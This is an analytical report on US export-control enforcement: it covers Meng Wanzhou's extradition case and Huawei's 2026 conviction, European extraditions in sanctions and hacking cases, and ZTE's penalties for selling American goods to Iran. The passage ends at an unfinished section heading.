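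Holmes's decision only allowed the case to continue, and she still had to decide whether the American evidence would justify a trial. The foreign minister, François-Philippe Champagne, called the ruling independent and "but one component in a multi-step legal process" in Global Affairs Canada's *Statement on the Supreme Court of British Columbia decision on double criminality* (2020). The law professor Lisa Silver argued in *Extraditing the Individual in the Meng Wanzhou Decision* (2020) that, despite its political intrigue, the case was at heart much like other Canadian extraditions. That was a fair description of the legal question in May 2020, but few other extradition cases have involved a president offering to intervene.

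### The abuse-of-process claims

Meng's lawyers also asked Holmes to end the case because officials in both countries had abused the process. A Canadian judge can stay, or permanently halt, an extradition if misconduct has made the hearing unfair or if continuing would damage the integrity of the courts, but judges rarely do so. The Attorney General of Canada's *Requesting State's Responding Submissions* (2021), a brief opposing one of Meng's claims, reviewed earlier cases and concluded that the conduct "must be extreme". In one case, an American judge and prosecutor had made threats that pushed the suspects to give up their hearing. In another, which ended in a Vancouver court in 2011, American officials had made misleading allegations and used the criminal process to pressure a man into dropping a lawsuit.

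Meng's lawyers claimed, among other things, that Canada's border agency and police had used a customs inspection during her three hours at the airport to gather evidence for the FBI. The Canadian warrant called for Meng's immediate arrest, but border officers questioned her first, and nobody told her about the warrant until they had finished. They asked about Huawei's business in Iran and took her phones and passcodes. They put the phones in special bags at the FBI's suggestion, and the passcodes ended up with the police, which a border agency official later called an error. In December 2019 Holmes granted Meng's application for more documents, a ruling listed in the British Columbia lawyers' magazine *The Advocate*. She described the government's evidence on the claim as "strategic in its character yet impoverished in its substance".

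When the officers testified in late 2020, the constable who arrested Meng said he had let the border officers go first because the airport was their jurisdiction and because she might resist, although a colleague's email had mentioned no safety concerns. Another officer had noted that a sergeant sent the phones' serial numbers to the FBI. The sergeant denied this in an affidavit and then refused to testify. However, a forensic examination showed that nobody had searched the phones, and the US said it no longer wanted them. The American case concerned a 2013 conversation and did not depend on anything Meng said at the airport. The defence had good evidence of carelessness and some evidence of deliberate misconduct, but it would have had trouble showing that the airport interview made the extradition hearing unfair.

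The claim about Donald Trump concerned comments he made during his first term. Ten days after the arrest, he told Reuters that he would intervene in the case if it helped to secure a trade deal with China. Meng's lawyer Scott Fenton called such comments "intimidating and corrosive of the rule of law". The remark suggested that Trump saw Meng as something to bargain with, which is hard to reconcile with a request for help in an ordinary fraud prosecution. Government lawyers replied that Trump had not intervened and had left office by the time Holmes heard the argument in 2021. Canadian courts ask mainly whether misconduct will do further harm if the case goes on, so his departure weakened the claim considerably. The remark also put no pressure on Meng to give up her hearing, unlike the threats in the earlier case.

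The defence also argued that the US had misled the Canadian court. A requesting state sends a summary of its evidence, and Meng's lawyers said the American summary had left out parts of two PowerPoint slides in which she told HSBC that Huawei and Skycom still worked together in Iran. It had also left out details of sanctions law that they thought would show HSBC had been in little danger. The government's lawyers answered that any summary leaves things out, that Meng had filed the complete presentation at her own bail hearing, and that the US had added context about the slides in December 2020. They said any gaps were a reason for the judge to look harder at the evidence, not to end the case.

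They were probably right about the remedy, since Holmes had admitted some of the missing material and could weigh it. The slides did not rebut the main allegation. They showed that Meng had disclosed a working relationship with Skycom, whereas the US said she had hidden Huawei's control of it. But they made it harder to say how much she had deceived the bank, and Holmes seemed to share that doubt. At hearings in August 2021, she asked whether a large bank with risk committees could reasonably have relied on one person's assurance about companies she did not control, when it had already read the Reuters reports. Holmes also said she had great difficulty understanding how the American summary supported the allegation of a crime. Under the Canadian cases she had cited in 2020, the US did not need to prove that HSBC relied on the lie, but it did need to connect the lie to a real risk.

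Meng's lawyers also claimed that the US had broken international law by prosecuting her for a conversation in Hong Kong. The case ended while Holmes was still considering her decision, so she never ruled on that claim, the other abuse claims or whether the evidence justified extradition. Even if she had ruled against Meng, the minister's decision and any appeals might have taken years more.

### The deal of September 2021

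On 24 September 2021 Meng signed a deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, as HSBC had in 2012. The US withdrew its extradition request, and Meng left for China that day. Within hours, China freed the two Canadians it had detained after her arrest.

Meng pleaded not guilty and paid no fine. In exchange for her release, she accepted a four-page statement of facts. She agreed that she had made untrue statements to HSBC about Huawei's relationship with Skycom, and that these had helped transactions pass through the US, at least some of which supported Huawei's work in Iran in violation of American sanctions. Meng admitted most of the facts that prosecutors would have used to prove fraud, but she did not admit the crime, though journalists have often written that she did. The Justice Department promised to drop the charges if she kept to the agreement until December 2022.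 Judge Ann Donnelly dismissed them that month, and prosecutors cannot bring them again.

Both sides had reason to settle. The judge had openly questioned the prosecutors' evidence, and if they lost in Vancouver, they would get nothing from Meng. By settling, Meng could go home at once instead of waiting for appeals. Her admission would mainly hurt her employer, which was still awaiting trial.

### Huawei's trial in Brooklyn

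Huawei tried to keep Meng's statement from the jury, but in June 2026 Donnelly, who was also in charge of the company's case, ruled that prosecutors could use it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Huawei CFO Meng’s admissions can be used against company at criminal trial* (2026). American courts normally protect defendants from the out-of-court statements of people they cannot question. Huawei claimed that protection and argued that it had its own right to remain silent, whatever Meng had said. Donnelly answered that Meng "was – and is still" the company's finance chief, that she had been describing her own work for Huawei, and that the company had adopted the statement. The statement therefore counted as Huawei's own, and the company did not need to question her about it.

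The trial opened in early September 2026. Days earlier, prosecutors had dropped two counts of conspiring to violate sanctions (MLex, *US to drop two counts in Huawei trial*, 2026), and 12 counts eventually went to the jury. The most ambitious was racketeering conspiracy, a charge Congress created for organised crime. Prosecutors alleged that Huawei had operated for years as a criminal enterprise that stole technology and lied about its business in sanctioned countries. The alleged thefts ranged from source code copied from the American company Cisco to part of a phone-testing robot that an employee took from a T-Mobile laboratory (Frank, *Huawei convicted in US as Chinese tech giant emerges as Nvidia rival*, 2026). The indictment had also covered business in North Korea and surveillance equipment that allegedly helped Iran spy on protesters in 2009, Broadband Breakfast reported. Huawei called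 itself "a prosecutorial target in search of a crime", according to Techstrong.it.

On 7 October Leigh Ann Sweeney, a former FBI agent who had worked on the investigation, read Meng's statement aloud to the jury, according to MLex's *US jury hears Huawei finance chief's bank fraud admission at company's trial*. Part of Huawei's defence was to dispute whether funds from the Iranian business could have reached its American payroll, and jurors heard days of testimony on the question, according to Law360's *Iran Money Trail Takes Center Stage At Huawei's RICO Trial*. In closing, the prosecutor Meredith Arfa told the jury that "the tone was set at the top" and listed lying to banks among the things that Huawei's leaders had done themselves.

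On 24 November the jury convicted Huawei on 10 of the 12 counts, including bank fraud, wire fraud, sanctions violations and conspiring to steal trade secrets. It acquitted the company of racketeering conspiracy and of conspiring to obstruct justice (Freifeld, 2026, *China's Huawei convicted in sprawling US criminal trial over Iran business*). Prosecutors had called more than 60 witnesses and the defence 15. The jury also convicted three Huawei subsidiaries, two of them American (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026, *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations*). No individual was on trial, so the verdict will not send anyone to prison. The court will sentence the companies in September 2027, and Frank puts the possible penalties in the billions of dollars.

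Huawei said the racketeering acquittal showed the allegations had no factual basis, and its lawyer Brian Heberlig said the company fully expected to appeal (Ganglani, *Huawei convicted on 10 counts in U.S. trial*, 2026). The acquittal does not show this, because the same jury convicted Huawei of most of the conduct prosecutors had described. The jurors rejected the theory that all of it formed one criminal enterprise. Beijing accused the US of "suppressing" Chinese companies (Asharq Al-Awsat, *Beijing Slams US for ‘Suppressing’ Chinese Firms After Huawei Conviction*, 2026). Foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said China supported its firms in defending their legitimate rights (Haberler, *Çin hükümeti, Huawei'nin ABD'de 10 suçlamadan mahkum edilmesine tepki gösterdi*, 2026).

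### What the arrest added

The US could have prosecuted Huawei without arresting anyone. Huawei had US subsidiaries, hired American lawyers and pleaded not guilty, and it could be tried without any executive in custody. Prosecutors already had the presentation, bankers who could testify about it and evidence of who really ran Skycom.

Without the arrest, prosecutors would not have had Meng's statement, because she had no reason to give one while she was free to stay in Shenzhen. Stanciuc (2026), in *Huawei CFO's admissions can be used against the company, US judge rules*, wrote that she gave it in exchange for her freedom and that, unlike outsiders' testimony, it came from inside the company. That matters in a fraud case, where prosecutors must prove that someone knew the statements at issue were false. Emails, badges and bank signatures can help prove this, but a defence lawyer can explain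 them away more easily than a finance chief's own account.

It is unclear how much the statement affected the verdict, since jurors do not give reasons. It bore directly on the bank and sanctions charges but had nothing to do with the theft of trade secrets, for which the jury also convicted Huawei. I think the statement strengthened the prosecution's case on the Iran counts but was probably not essential to it.

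The arrest also led to Holmes's ruling on double criminality. An indictment of the company alone could not have done so, because companies are not extradited. Courts in other countries do not have to follow the ruling, but it gives prosecutors a reasoned precedent for treating a lie about sanctions as fraud in a country without those sanctions. Holmes never ruled on the evidence, so the case offers much less guidance on how strong a summary of the evidence the US needs to send.

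The arrest achieved little as punishment. Meng lost almost three years, mostly under restrictions in Vancouver, but she kept her job and returned to a hero's welcome at Huawei. Other executives may have become more careful about where they change planes, though that would be hard to measure and would not necessarily make them more likely to obey the law.

Meng's arrest did little to keep technology from Huawei. The charges against her were about what she told a bank in 2013, not about any shipment. Huawei's addition to the Entity List in 2019 and the 2020 rule on foreign-made chips restricted its supplies, and neither required an arrest. Despite these restrictions, Huawei reported revenue of 880.9 billion yuan ($126 billion) for 2025 and now makes the AI chips China depends on most. Dexter Tiff Roberts of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Ganglani that the verdict was unlikely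 to slow Huawei and would probably strengthen Beijing's resolve to support it.

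## How often does extradition succeed in other technology cases?

In the European cases that have become public, the US has usually secured the extradition of people it accused of smuggling electronics or stealing research, often within a year of their arrest. Outcomes after extradition vary more. Meng Wanzhou's case is a poor guide to the others because she waited almost 34 months in Vancouver and no judge ever ruled on whether Canada should surrender her.

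| Person | Main conduct charged | Arrest | Months from arrest to surrender | Position by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artem Uss, Russian | Sending military technology to Russia and shipping Venezuelan oil | Milan, October 2022 | Never surrendered | Escaped to Russia in 2023 |
| Andrey Shevlyakov, Estonian | Supplying electronics to Russian defence contractors | Estonia, March 2023 | 29 | Pleaded guilty in July 2026 |
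| Arthur Petrov, Russian and German | Sending microelectronics to Russia | Cyprus, August 2023 | About 12 | Returned in a prisoner exchange in April 2025 |
| Xu Zewei, Chinese | Hacking universities and companies | Milan, July 2025 | Almost 10 | Charged, denies it |
| Alexander Suvorov, Russian | Sending microelectronics to Russia through Hong Kong | Stockholm, December 2025 | Between 9 and 10 | Charged, denies it |

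### Three surrenders over electronics for Russia

Suvorov's case looks most like a chip-smuggling case. Prosecutors allege that from about March 2022 to April 2023 he ran front companies in Hong Kong that ordered components from American suppliers and sent them on to Russia (Justice Department, *Russian National Arrested and Extradited to New York*, 2026). Some of the parts could be used in military radar and communications. The Insider, a Russian investigative outlet, traced the ownership of one company, GS Group Limited, to Suvorov and found that he regularly flew to Hong Kong (*Sweden extradites to the U.S. a Russian national*, 2026).

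An American court issued a warrant for a Russian citizen in the summer of 2025, and the Swedish security service arrested him in late December. The Moscow Times' *Sweden Arrests Russian Citizen at U.S. Request* (2026) reported the case in February without naming him. His extradition then had to go through the prosecutor general, the Supreme Court and the government. Duane Morris' *Sweden* (2026), a law firm's blog post of 4 September, reported that the court had approved it, and Sweden handed him over on 15 October. Moscow objected throughout. Foreign ministry spokeswoman Maria Zakharova said that Russia regarded legal action based on unilateral sanctions as void, according to the Russian tabloid Life.ru's *Россиянина экстрадируют из Швеции в США по делу о контрабанде компонентов* (2026).

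Shevlyakov was already on the Entity List when Estonia arrested him, so BIS had tried a milder measure first. Prosecutors said he evaded the listing with shell companies and false names, and misled American suppliers about where the goods were going. He also carried some of the goods across the border himself. Officers who searched his car on one trip found semiconductors among the groceries and in the spare tyre compartment, according to the Justice Department's *Estonian National Extradited to the United States to Face Charges*. Estonia extradited him, its own citizen, after 29 months. He admitted conspiring to violate export regulations, agreed to forfeit about $1.5 million and faces up to 40 years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *Estonian citizen who procured electronics for the Russian military on trial* (2026). Estonia also extradited Vadim Konoshchenok, whom the Justice Department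 called a suspected Russian intelligence operative.

Petrov's extradition was less certain. He allegedly used a shell company in Cyprus to buy microcontrollers from American distributors, telling them the parts were for fire-safety systems, and then passed them through third countries to Electrocom, a St Petersburg company that supplied Russia's arms makers. A district court in Larnaca refused to extradite him, according to The Insider's *Cypriot court refuses U.S. request to extradite Russian national*. The Cypriot proceedings eventually ended in approval, and the justice minister signed the extradition order on 18 July 2024, according to the Justice Department's *Russian-German National Extradited for Illegally Exporting to Russia Sensitive U.S.-Sourced Microelectronics*. He was in New York by August.

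### The escape from Milan

Italian police arrested Artem Uss, the son of a Siberian governor, at Milan's Malpensa airport on 17 October 2022. American prosecutors accused him and four other Russians of buying military technology from American manufacturers, shipping it to Russia through a German company, and using the same company to move Venezuelan oil.

On 21 March 2023 a Milan appeals court agreed to surrender Uss on two of the four counts, bank fraud and breaking the American embargo on Venezuela. It refused the charge of smuggling military technology for lack of evidence, and the money-laundering charge because of double jeopardy, the rule against trying someone twice for the same thing (Parodi, 2023, *Italy agrees to transfer Russian suspect to United States*). The technology charge therefore failed on the evidence rather than on double criminality. If Uss had gone to New York, the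 rule of specialty would have stopped prosecutors from trying him on that charge, the only one that concerned technology controls, unless Italy later consented.

Artem Uss escaped the day after the ruling. His electronic tag set off an alarm, and police found his house outside Milan empty, according to the Cyprus Mail's *Russian suspect facing extradition from Italy to U.S. evades house arrest* (2023). The US had foreseen the escape and asked in writing for him to be moved back to prison. The Milan court said that the justice minister, Carlo Nordio, had never passed the letter on, according to ANSA's *Nordio didn't send US request to return Uss to jail* (2023). From Russia, Uss complained of the Italian court's "clear political bias", CBS News reported, although the judges had rejected half of the American request. In June 2024 police arrested a Russian living in Switzerland over the escape,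 according to ANSA's *Russian man arrested over Artem Uss escape* (2024).

Russia had also tried to get Uss back legally. After his arrest, a Russian court issued a warrant for him for alleged money laundering, and Russia asked Italy to extradite him there instead of to the United States. Decode39's *Russian manager flees Milan house arrest before US extradition* says the request was quite possibly meant to protect him. When two states request the same person, the host country has to choose, and the competing request gives it a respectable legal reason to send him home if it wants to avoid a quarrel with his own state.

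### The hacking case against Xu Zewei

Italy extradited Xu Zewei, a Chinese citizen, to the United States. Italian police arrested him on 3 July 2025 as he got off a flight from China in Milan. Prosecutors allege that he worked for a Shanghai company that hacked on behalf of China's Ministry of State Security, and that in 2020 he broke into a Texas university's network and copied the mailboxes of researchers working on COVID-19. They also accuse him of taking part in HAFNIUM, a campaign that exploited flaws in Microsoft's email server software and compromised more than 12,700 American organisations, according to the Justice Department's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*. Xu denies the charges, and his lawyer said the police had the wrong man.

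Italy's top court rejected Xu's appeal on 16 April 2026, according to ANSA's *Italy extradites Chinese ‘hacker’ to the United States*, and Italy handed him over nine days later. Xu's lawyers told Il Sole 24 Ore (2026) that they learned of the handover from the press and confirmed it with the prison in Pavia. Beijing accused the US of "fabricating charges through political manipulation" and urged Italy to correct its mistake and avoid "becoming an accomplice" (Parodi, Balmer and Za, 2026, *Italy extradites suspected Chinese hacker wanted by US authorities*).

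Such extraditions are uncommon. FDD's *U.S. Conducts Rare Extradition of Alleged Chinese Cyber Spy* (2026), a brief from a Washington think tank, reports only one earlier conviction of a Chinese intelligence officer extradited on hacking charges. The brief attributes much of this to the limits of the treaty system, since many Chinese hackers charged by the US stay in China.

### Why hacking and theft are easier than licence offences

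Hacking charges pass the double criminality test easily. The alleged intrusion into the Texas university would still be a crime if it had happened in Bologna, and a judge would not need to know anything about American policy to see that. Italian police therefore listed familiar offences when they announced the handover, including unauthorised access to computer systems, computer fraud and identity theft. Trade secret theft is much the same, because the owner did not agree to part with the secret.

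Extradition for an unlicensed sale is harder, because the host country may not require a licence for that product and customer. Allies may reasonably disagree about this, and a government may change its mind, as the US did over the H200.

Hacking cases also avoid much of the argument over territory, because the hacked computer is in the US even if the hacker is in Shanghai. This has mattered more in Britain since 2025, when the UK Supreme Court blocked the extradition of a man whom the US accused of insider dealing. He had acted largely outside the US, and the judges asked whether British law would punish equivalent conduct abroad. The barrister David Walbank writes in the New Law Journal that the judgment, *El-Khouri*, is thought to have caused "consternation" in the Justice Department (*No trading places with the dual criminality safeguard*, 2025). A reseller in Malaysia who ships a chip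 to China without dealing with anyone in the US could make a similar argument in a British court much more easily than a hacker could.

Yet European states did extradite people on export charges in the Russian cases, including where prosecutors had not added fraud charges. Suvorov is charged with smuggling, money laundering and violating ECRA, but not fraud. Petrov faced 11 counts both when the Larnaca court refused the extradition request and when he arrived in New York, so Cyprus seems not to have struck any out. Four of those counts were for violating ECRA or conspiring to violate it.

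The most likely explanation is that European law had caught up with American law. Since 2022 the EU has banned the sale of a long list of electronics to Russia, and its member states punish people who break the ban. Belgian authorities, for example, detained a Russian, Viktor Labin, over alleged exports to Russia's military and prepared to try him themselves, according to Duane Morris. A Swedish judge could find a Swedish crime that corresponded to Suvorov's alleged conduct. The Swedish Supreme Court's *Beslut B 3232-26* (2026), a July ruling in a Moldovan case, explains that the foreign and Swedish provisions need only overlap on the alleged act.

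The EU has no comparable ban for China. A Stockholm court considering an extradition request over Nvidia chips sent to Shenzhen could not rely on the sanctions against Russia. It would have to find another Swedish offence or accept a fraud charge.

### Chinese nationals and export charges

Host states do extradite Chinese citizens to the US, but mostly for crimes other than export offences. In October 2026 the Netherlands extradited Zheng Zhao over an alleged cryptocurrency scam run from Cambodia, according to the Justice Department's *Chinese National Extradited for Alleged Role in Multimillion-Dollar Cryptocurrency Scam* (2026). Guatemala took about six months to extradite Wenshen Xu, who later admitted importing cocaine, according to IANS's *Chinese national in US admits conspiracy with transnational drug cartel* (2026). Xu Zewei was not wanted for an export offence either.

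Extraditions of Chinese nationals purely for breaking export controls are hard to find. The case of Sihai Cheng comes close. Britain extradited him in 2014 on export and smuggling charges, and he pleaded guilty. But Cheng's pressure sensors went to Iran, and Britain had its own sanctions against Iran's nuclear programme. A request over goods sent to China would be much harder to win if the host country did not have the same rule. There may be less publicised cases, particularly older ones, but prosecutors who plan to have a chip broker arrested abroad cannot count on many precedents.

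### What decides the outcome

All the host countries in the table belong to the EU. So do France, which extradited Yana Leonova over aviation parts sent to Russia, and Bulgaria, which surrendered two Russians over sanctioned metal products, as Duane Morris recorded. These governments are friendly to Washington and have their own sanctions on Russia, so it is difficult to tell whether the friendly relations or the sanctions mattered more.

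The EU had no embargo on Venezuelan oil, yet the Milan court in Uss's case accepted the charge of breaking the American one. This suggests that a friendly court may take a generous view of a foreign sanctions offence even without a close match in its own law. However, a Cypriot court at first refused to extradite Petrov, although Cyprus had strong legal reasons to cooperate. Georgia may provide better evidence, because it has not joined the Western sanctions on Russia, yet its authorities arrested a Russian, Tatiana Kurashkevich, at Tbilisi airport over aircraft parts.

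The suspect's own government also matters, mostly after the arrest. Russia protested over Suvorov, filed a rival extradition request for Uss and traded for Petrov. After Italy arrested Mohammad Abedini at American request, Iran detained the Italian journalist Cecilia Sala and obtained Abedini's release. As far as is publicly known, China responded to Xu's extradition only with statements. Shevlyakov was a citizen of the state that arrested him, so he had no foreign government to bargain for him, and he is the only person in the table whom an American court has convicted. This is only one case, but it is consistent with rival governments protecting their own procurement agents.

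Appeals give those governments time to act. In the Italian Ministry of Justice's *Interrogazione a risposta scritta n. 4-08189* (2026), Nordio told members of parliament how the extradition of a Kazakh citizen wanted on hacking charges had proceeded. The request for provisional arrest arrived on 30 July 2025, and the ministry sent the full request to the appeals court in Bologna on 17 September. The court approved it three months later, the top court confirmed the decision on 28 January 2026, and Nordio signed the order on 17 February. The process took less than seven months in a case that went smoothly, and the suspect then brought a separate challenge in the administrative courts.

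Nordio told parliament that the treaty with the US lists the only grounds for refusal, and that the suspect's offer to share useful information was not among them. This leaves an Italian minister little formal choice, but ministers also decide how quickly papers move and whether a request for stricter detention reaches a judge. Uss escaped through a lapse of that kind, whereas Xu was in prison when the order came.

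### Prisoner exchanges

A successful extradition may not lead to a verdict. On 10 April 2025, about eight months after Petrov reached New York, the US exchanged him in Abu Dhabi for Ksenia Karelina, a dual American and Russian citizen whom Russia had imprisoned over a donation of around $50 to a Ukraine relief effort (Shelton, 2025, *Russia frees Ksenia Karelina in prisoner swap with US*).

Petrov had spent less than 20 months in custody in the two countries. He was accused of helping to ship controlled electronics worth just over $225,000, and each export count carried up to 20 years. The US benefited by recovering a citizen held on a flimsy charge, but gave up the trial and whatever leverage it had to make Petrov talk about the rest of the network. His two alleged partners at Electrocom were still at large.

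Prisoner exchanges also make arrest less of a threat to people whose governments will trade for them. A courier with no connections still has to fear a long sentence, but someone who buys parts for a foreign army may reasonably expect his government to get him back in a year or two. That government, in turn, has a reason to hold foreigners it can trade. Host states may also take exchanges into account when they consider extradition requests. Cyprus spent a year deciding whether Petrov should face trial, and he never did. A defence lawyer in the next case could argue, as Meng's did about Trump's remark, that the US wants a person to bargain with.

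### Why the public record flatters the method

The 80% success rate implied by four surrenders in five cases means very little, because the Justice Department issues a press release when a suspect arrives but seldom when a request fails. The Larnaca refusal became known because the Russian state news agency TASS reported it, with a comment from Petrov. Details can be scarce even when extradition succeeds. Duane Morris noted that the announcement of Leonova's extradition gave little information about when France had arrested her or whether she had fought the case.

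The public record omits people who were charged under seal and never caught. A grand jury indicted Xu Zewei in November 2023, and the court kept the indictment secret until after his arrest some 20 months later, according to the Justice Department. If he had not gone abroad on holiday, the indictment might still be secret. Nobody outside the government knows how many similar indictments remain sealed.

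The success rate is lower when counted by defendant instead of by case. Prosecutors charged Xu alongside Zhang Yu, who remains at large, and Petrov alongside two colleagues who had not been caught either. In those two successful cases, the US charged five people and gained custody of two.

Prosecutors also choose where to seek arrests. They are more likely to seek one in Estonia, whose security service helps them investigate, than in a country whose courts they expect to refuse extradition, and they have no extradition treaty with the United Arab Emirates. The European cases therefore show that extradition usually works when a suspect enters a friendly state that punishes the same conduct. They are much weaker evidence about Malaysia or Thailand, where more of the chip trade passes and prosecutors can't assume either condition holds.

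## How were ZTE's executives penalised without arrests, and what can personal sanctions do?

Extradition works only when a suspect travels to a country that will hand them over. The US extradited none of the executives of ZTE, a telecoms manufacturer in Shenzhen that sold American equipment to Iran. Instead, it made the company plead guilty and dismiss the managers who had planned the scheme. When ZTE lied about disciplining other staff, BIS cut off its American supplies and restored them only after ZTE agreed to replace its entire leadership. BIS also put a former chief executive, Shi Lirong, on the Entity List himself. Prosecutors have announced no charges against any executive over the Iranian sales.

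### The sales to Iran

In 2010 ZTE agreed to supply two Iranian telecoms companies. Both contracts needed American parts, and one included a surveillance system for law enforcement. ZTE knew that it needed US licences and was very unlikely to get them, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Factual Resume*, a statement of facts that the company accepted as true when it pleaded guilty. Its managers planned to hide ZTE's role by having what they called an "isolation company" buy the American parts and send them to Iran. This was Beijing 8 Star, a small firm that two ZTE employees had set up as a side business.

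8 Star had no trading history or reputation, so ZTE ended up shipping the parts itself. It packed them among its own products and did not identify them on its customs forms. It thought officials were unlikely to search such a well-known company's containers.

In 2011 senior managers asked a team to find a safer method. By early September four of them had signed its proposal: the chief executive, the general counsel, and the executive vice presidents for sales and logistics. They conceded that under the existing arrangement "the risk cut-off is not effective" and proposed new isolation companies to supply American parts to countries under US embargo. They also recorded that ZTE had been sending such parts to Sudan, North Korea, Syria and Cuba without licences. Prosecutors in smuggling cases usually have to infer what a company's leaders knew, but ZTE's leaders had signed a written plan.

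Reuters reported the surveillance sale in March 2012. BIS and the FBI began to investigate, and ZTE stopped sending new American equipment to Iran that summer. Its staff in Tehran pressed the company to resume, and the chief executive and executive vice presidents agreed, partly because they feared penalties under the Iranian contracts. From 2014 ZTE used a more plausible isolation company, a large Chinese manufacturer with an established export business. The contract required the manufacturer to obey all export laws, including American ones, although the main purpose of the deal was to get the goods to Iran.

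Meanwhile ZTE's defence lawyers, unaware that the sales had resumed, were assuring the Justice Department that the sales had stopped. In January 2016 the lawyers asked ZTE to give its outside accountants fuller access to its computer systems. The then chief executive told three senior managers that the IT department had to hide the newer sales. A team of about 13 people removed the records, and ZTE set their email accounts to delete everything each night. Each member agreed in writing to pay ZTE 1 million yuan (about $150,000) if they revealed the work. Over six years ZTE sent Iran about $32 million of American goods.

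### The 2017 plea

In March 2016 BIS added ZTE and three related entities to the Entity List and published two internal ZTE documents that described the scheme (available in Iran Watch, *Documents Pertaining to the Addition of ZTE Corporation and Related Entities*, 2016). Akin Gump's *U.S. Export Controls Restrictions Imposed on Chinese Telecommunications Giant ZTE* cites a Bloomberg estimate that American suppliers provided 43% of the inputs for the phones and network equipment ZTE made in China, so the restrictions could have crippled the company. Within weeks BIS temporarily lifted most of them, and it renewed this relief four times over the following year. In April 2016 ZTE let its lawyers tell prosecutors that its senior managers had lied.

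ZTE pleaded guilty in March 2017 to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and lying to federal investigators. It agreed to pay about $430 million to the Justice Department, $361 million to Commerce and $101 million to the Treasury, a total of $892 million. Commerce suspended a further $300 million, which ZTE would owe if it broke the agreement. The criminal fine was the largest in any IEEPA prosecution up to then, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million*.

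The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* also gave ZTE six months to part with the four managers who had signed the 2011 proposal. ZTE promised its best efforts to make current and former staff available for interviews and testimony, but could withhold anything covered by China's state secrets law. That exception could be wide, since the Chinese government decides what counts as a state secret. In return, prosecutors promised to bring no more charges over the affair against ZTE or its subsidiaries, but they kept the right to charge its directors, officers and employees.

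The company also had to accept outside supervision. Judge Ed Kinkeade, who took the plea in Texas, rejected the monitor that ZTE and prosecutors had agreed on and gave the court a larger role (Monahan, Snyder and colleagues, *ZTE Update*, 2017).

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took ZTE off the Entity List on 29 March 2017 and added Shi Lirong in the same notice, *Removal of Certain Persons From the Entity List* (2017). Shi had been chief executive when the documents were signed and had approved one of them, but he no longer ran the company. The notice did not add any of the other three signatories.

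### The reprimands ZTE never sent

ZTE told the US government, in letters of November 2016 and July 2017, that it had disciplined or would discipline 39 employees involved in the scheme. Some were to receive written reprimands and lose 30% to 50% of their 2016 bonuses. In February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for proof. ZTE sent the employees their reprimands about a month later and admitted that it had not done so before. BIS's *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation* reports that all but one of these employees had received their bonuses.

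ZTE wanted time to investigate and asked why it would have risked a $300 million penalty and a ban that would "effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending letters and cutting bonuses. BIS replied that ZTE's reasons did not matter because it had already admitted the false statements, and that the company had taken equally irrational risks throughout the Iranian affair. ZTE most likely took the risk because it did not want to punish people for carrying out a plan its own leaders had approved. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross said that ZTE had lied when first caught, during its reprieve and again on probation (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

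BIS could have collected the suspended $300 million, but it reasoned that this was unlikely to make ZTE truthful when $892 million had not. On 15 April 2018 it imposed a seven-year denial order instead. The order barred ZTE from trade in items subject to the EAR, and barred everyone else from supplying it with such items, servicing them or helping to pay for them. The ban also covered ZTE's directors, officers and employees whenever they acted for the company. BIS could extend it, after giving notice, to people connected with ZTE through ownership or a responsible position.

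ZTE lost its supply of chips and software and halted its main operations. President Trump, who was negotiating a trade deal with China, announced in May that he was working with President Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, and complained of "Too many jobs in China lost". His trade adviser Peter Navarro said Trump had agreed to lift the ban as a personal favour to Xi, Malay Mail (2018) reported. The Senate voted in June to restore the penalties, but Congress dropped the provision from the final bill.

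Under the new settlement, ZTE paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, which BIS could claim if the company broke the rules again. It had to replace the boards of two companies within 30 days and dismiss everyone ranked senior vice president or higher. By early July it had new technology and finance chiefs and a new chief executive, Xu Ziyang, who had run its European business (SiliconANGLE, 2018). BIS also chose compliance coordinators to monitor ZTE's exports in real time for ten years and report to BIS, according to AJOT's *ZTE Board, Management Changes and Strictest BIS Compliance Requirements Ever*.

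The ban ended on 13 July 2018, 89 days after it began, but the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept a suspended ten-year denial order in reserve (*Order Terminating Denial Order Issued on April 15, 2018*, 2018).

Kinkeade also extended the criminal probation from three years to five because of the false letters. As the probation neared its end, he considered whether ZTE had violated it again. Prosecutors in Georgia had accused a former ZTE research director of conspiring to bring Chinese researchers to the US on fraudulent visas. They did not charge the company, but Kinkeade held ZTE responsible for the director's actions, according to Silicon UK's *US Court Ends China's ZTE Probation*. He found the allegations true, but on 22 March 2022 he let the probation end because it had reached the legal maximum, Freifeld reported. Marco Rubio, then a senator, complained to the Commerce and Justice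 departments that the judge had seemed unconvinced of ZTE's commitment to reform (Rubio (2022)).

The 2018 settlement with Commerce still applies. ZTE may have to pay more than $1 billion over alleged bribery in South America and elsewhere, according to Reuters' *China's ZTE may pay more than $1 billion to the US* (2025). One of Reuters' sources said Commerce was reviewing whether ZTE had broken the 2018 agreement, which could allow the department to ban American supplies to the company again. ZTE still buys from Intel, AMD and Qualcomm.

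### Why prosecutors did not seek extradition

The executives lived in China, which does not extradite its own citizens, but this only partly explains why none were arrested. At least some were within reach of American agents, who served grand jury subpoenas on several senior managers of ZTE and its US subsidiary in 2013 and 2014. Investigators did not yet know that ZTE was resuming its sales or lying to its own lawyers. By the time the company admitted this in 2016, BIS had published the 2011 proposal, and its signatories had good reason not to leave China.

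Prosecutors also had less need of ZTE's executives. The company could not ignore an American court because it had a subsidiary in Texas and depended on American parts. It admitted everything in writing, so prosecutors did not need a witness to explain who had known what. Huawei contested similar allegations about Iran until a jury convicted it in November 2026, so the US had more need of a statement from Meng Wanzhou. At the start of the trial, a prosecutor told jurors that a top executive's deal would seal the company's fate, according to Law360's *Feds' NY RICO Case Against Huawei Packs A Punch, Jury Told*.

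Prosecutors may have charged some of ZTE's managers in secret, as they did Xu Zewei. Otherwise it is probably too late to charge them, because the usual limit for federal charges is five years and the Iranian shipments ended in January 2016.

### Did the denial order do more than an arrest could?

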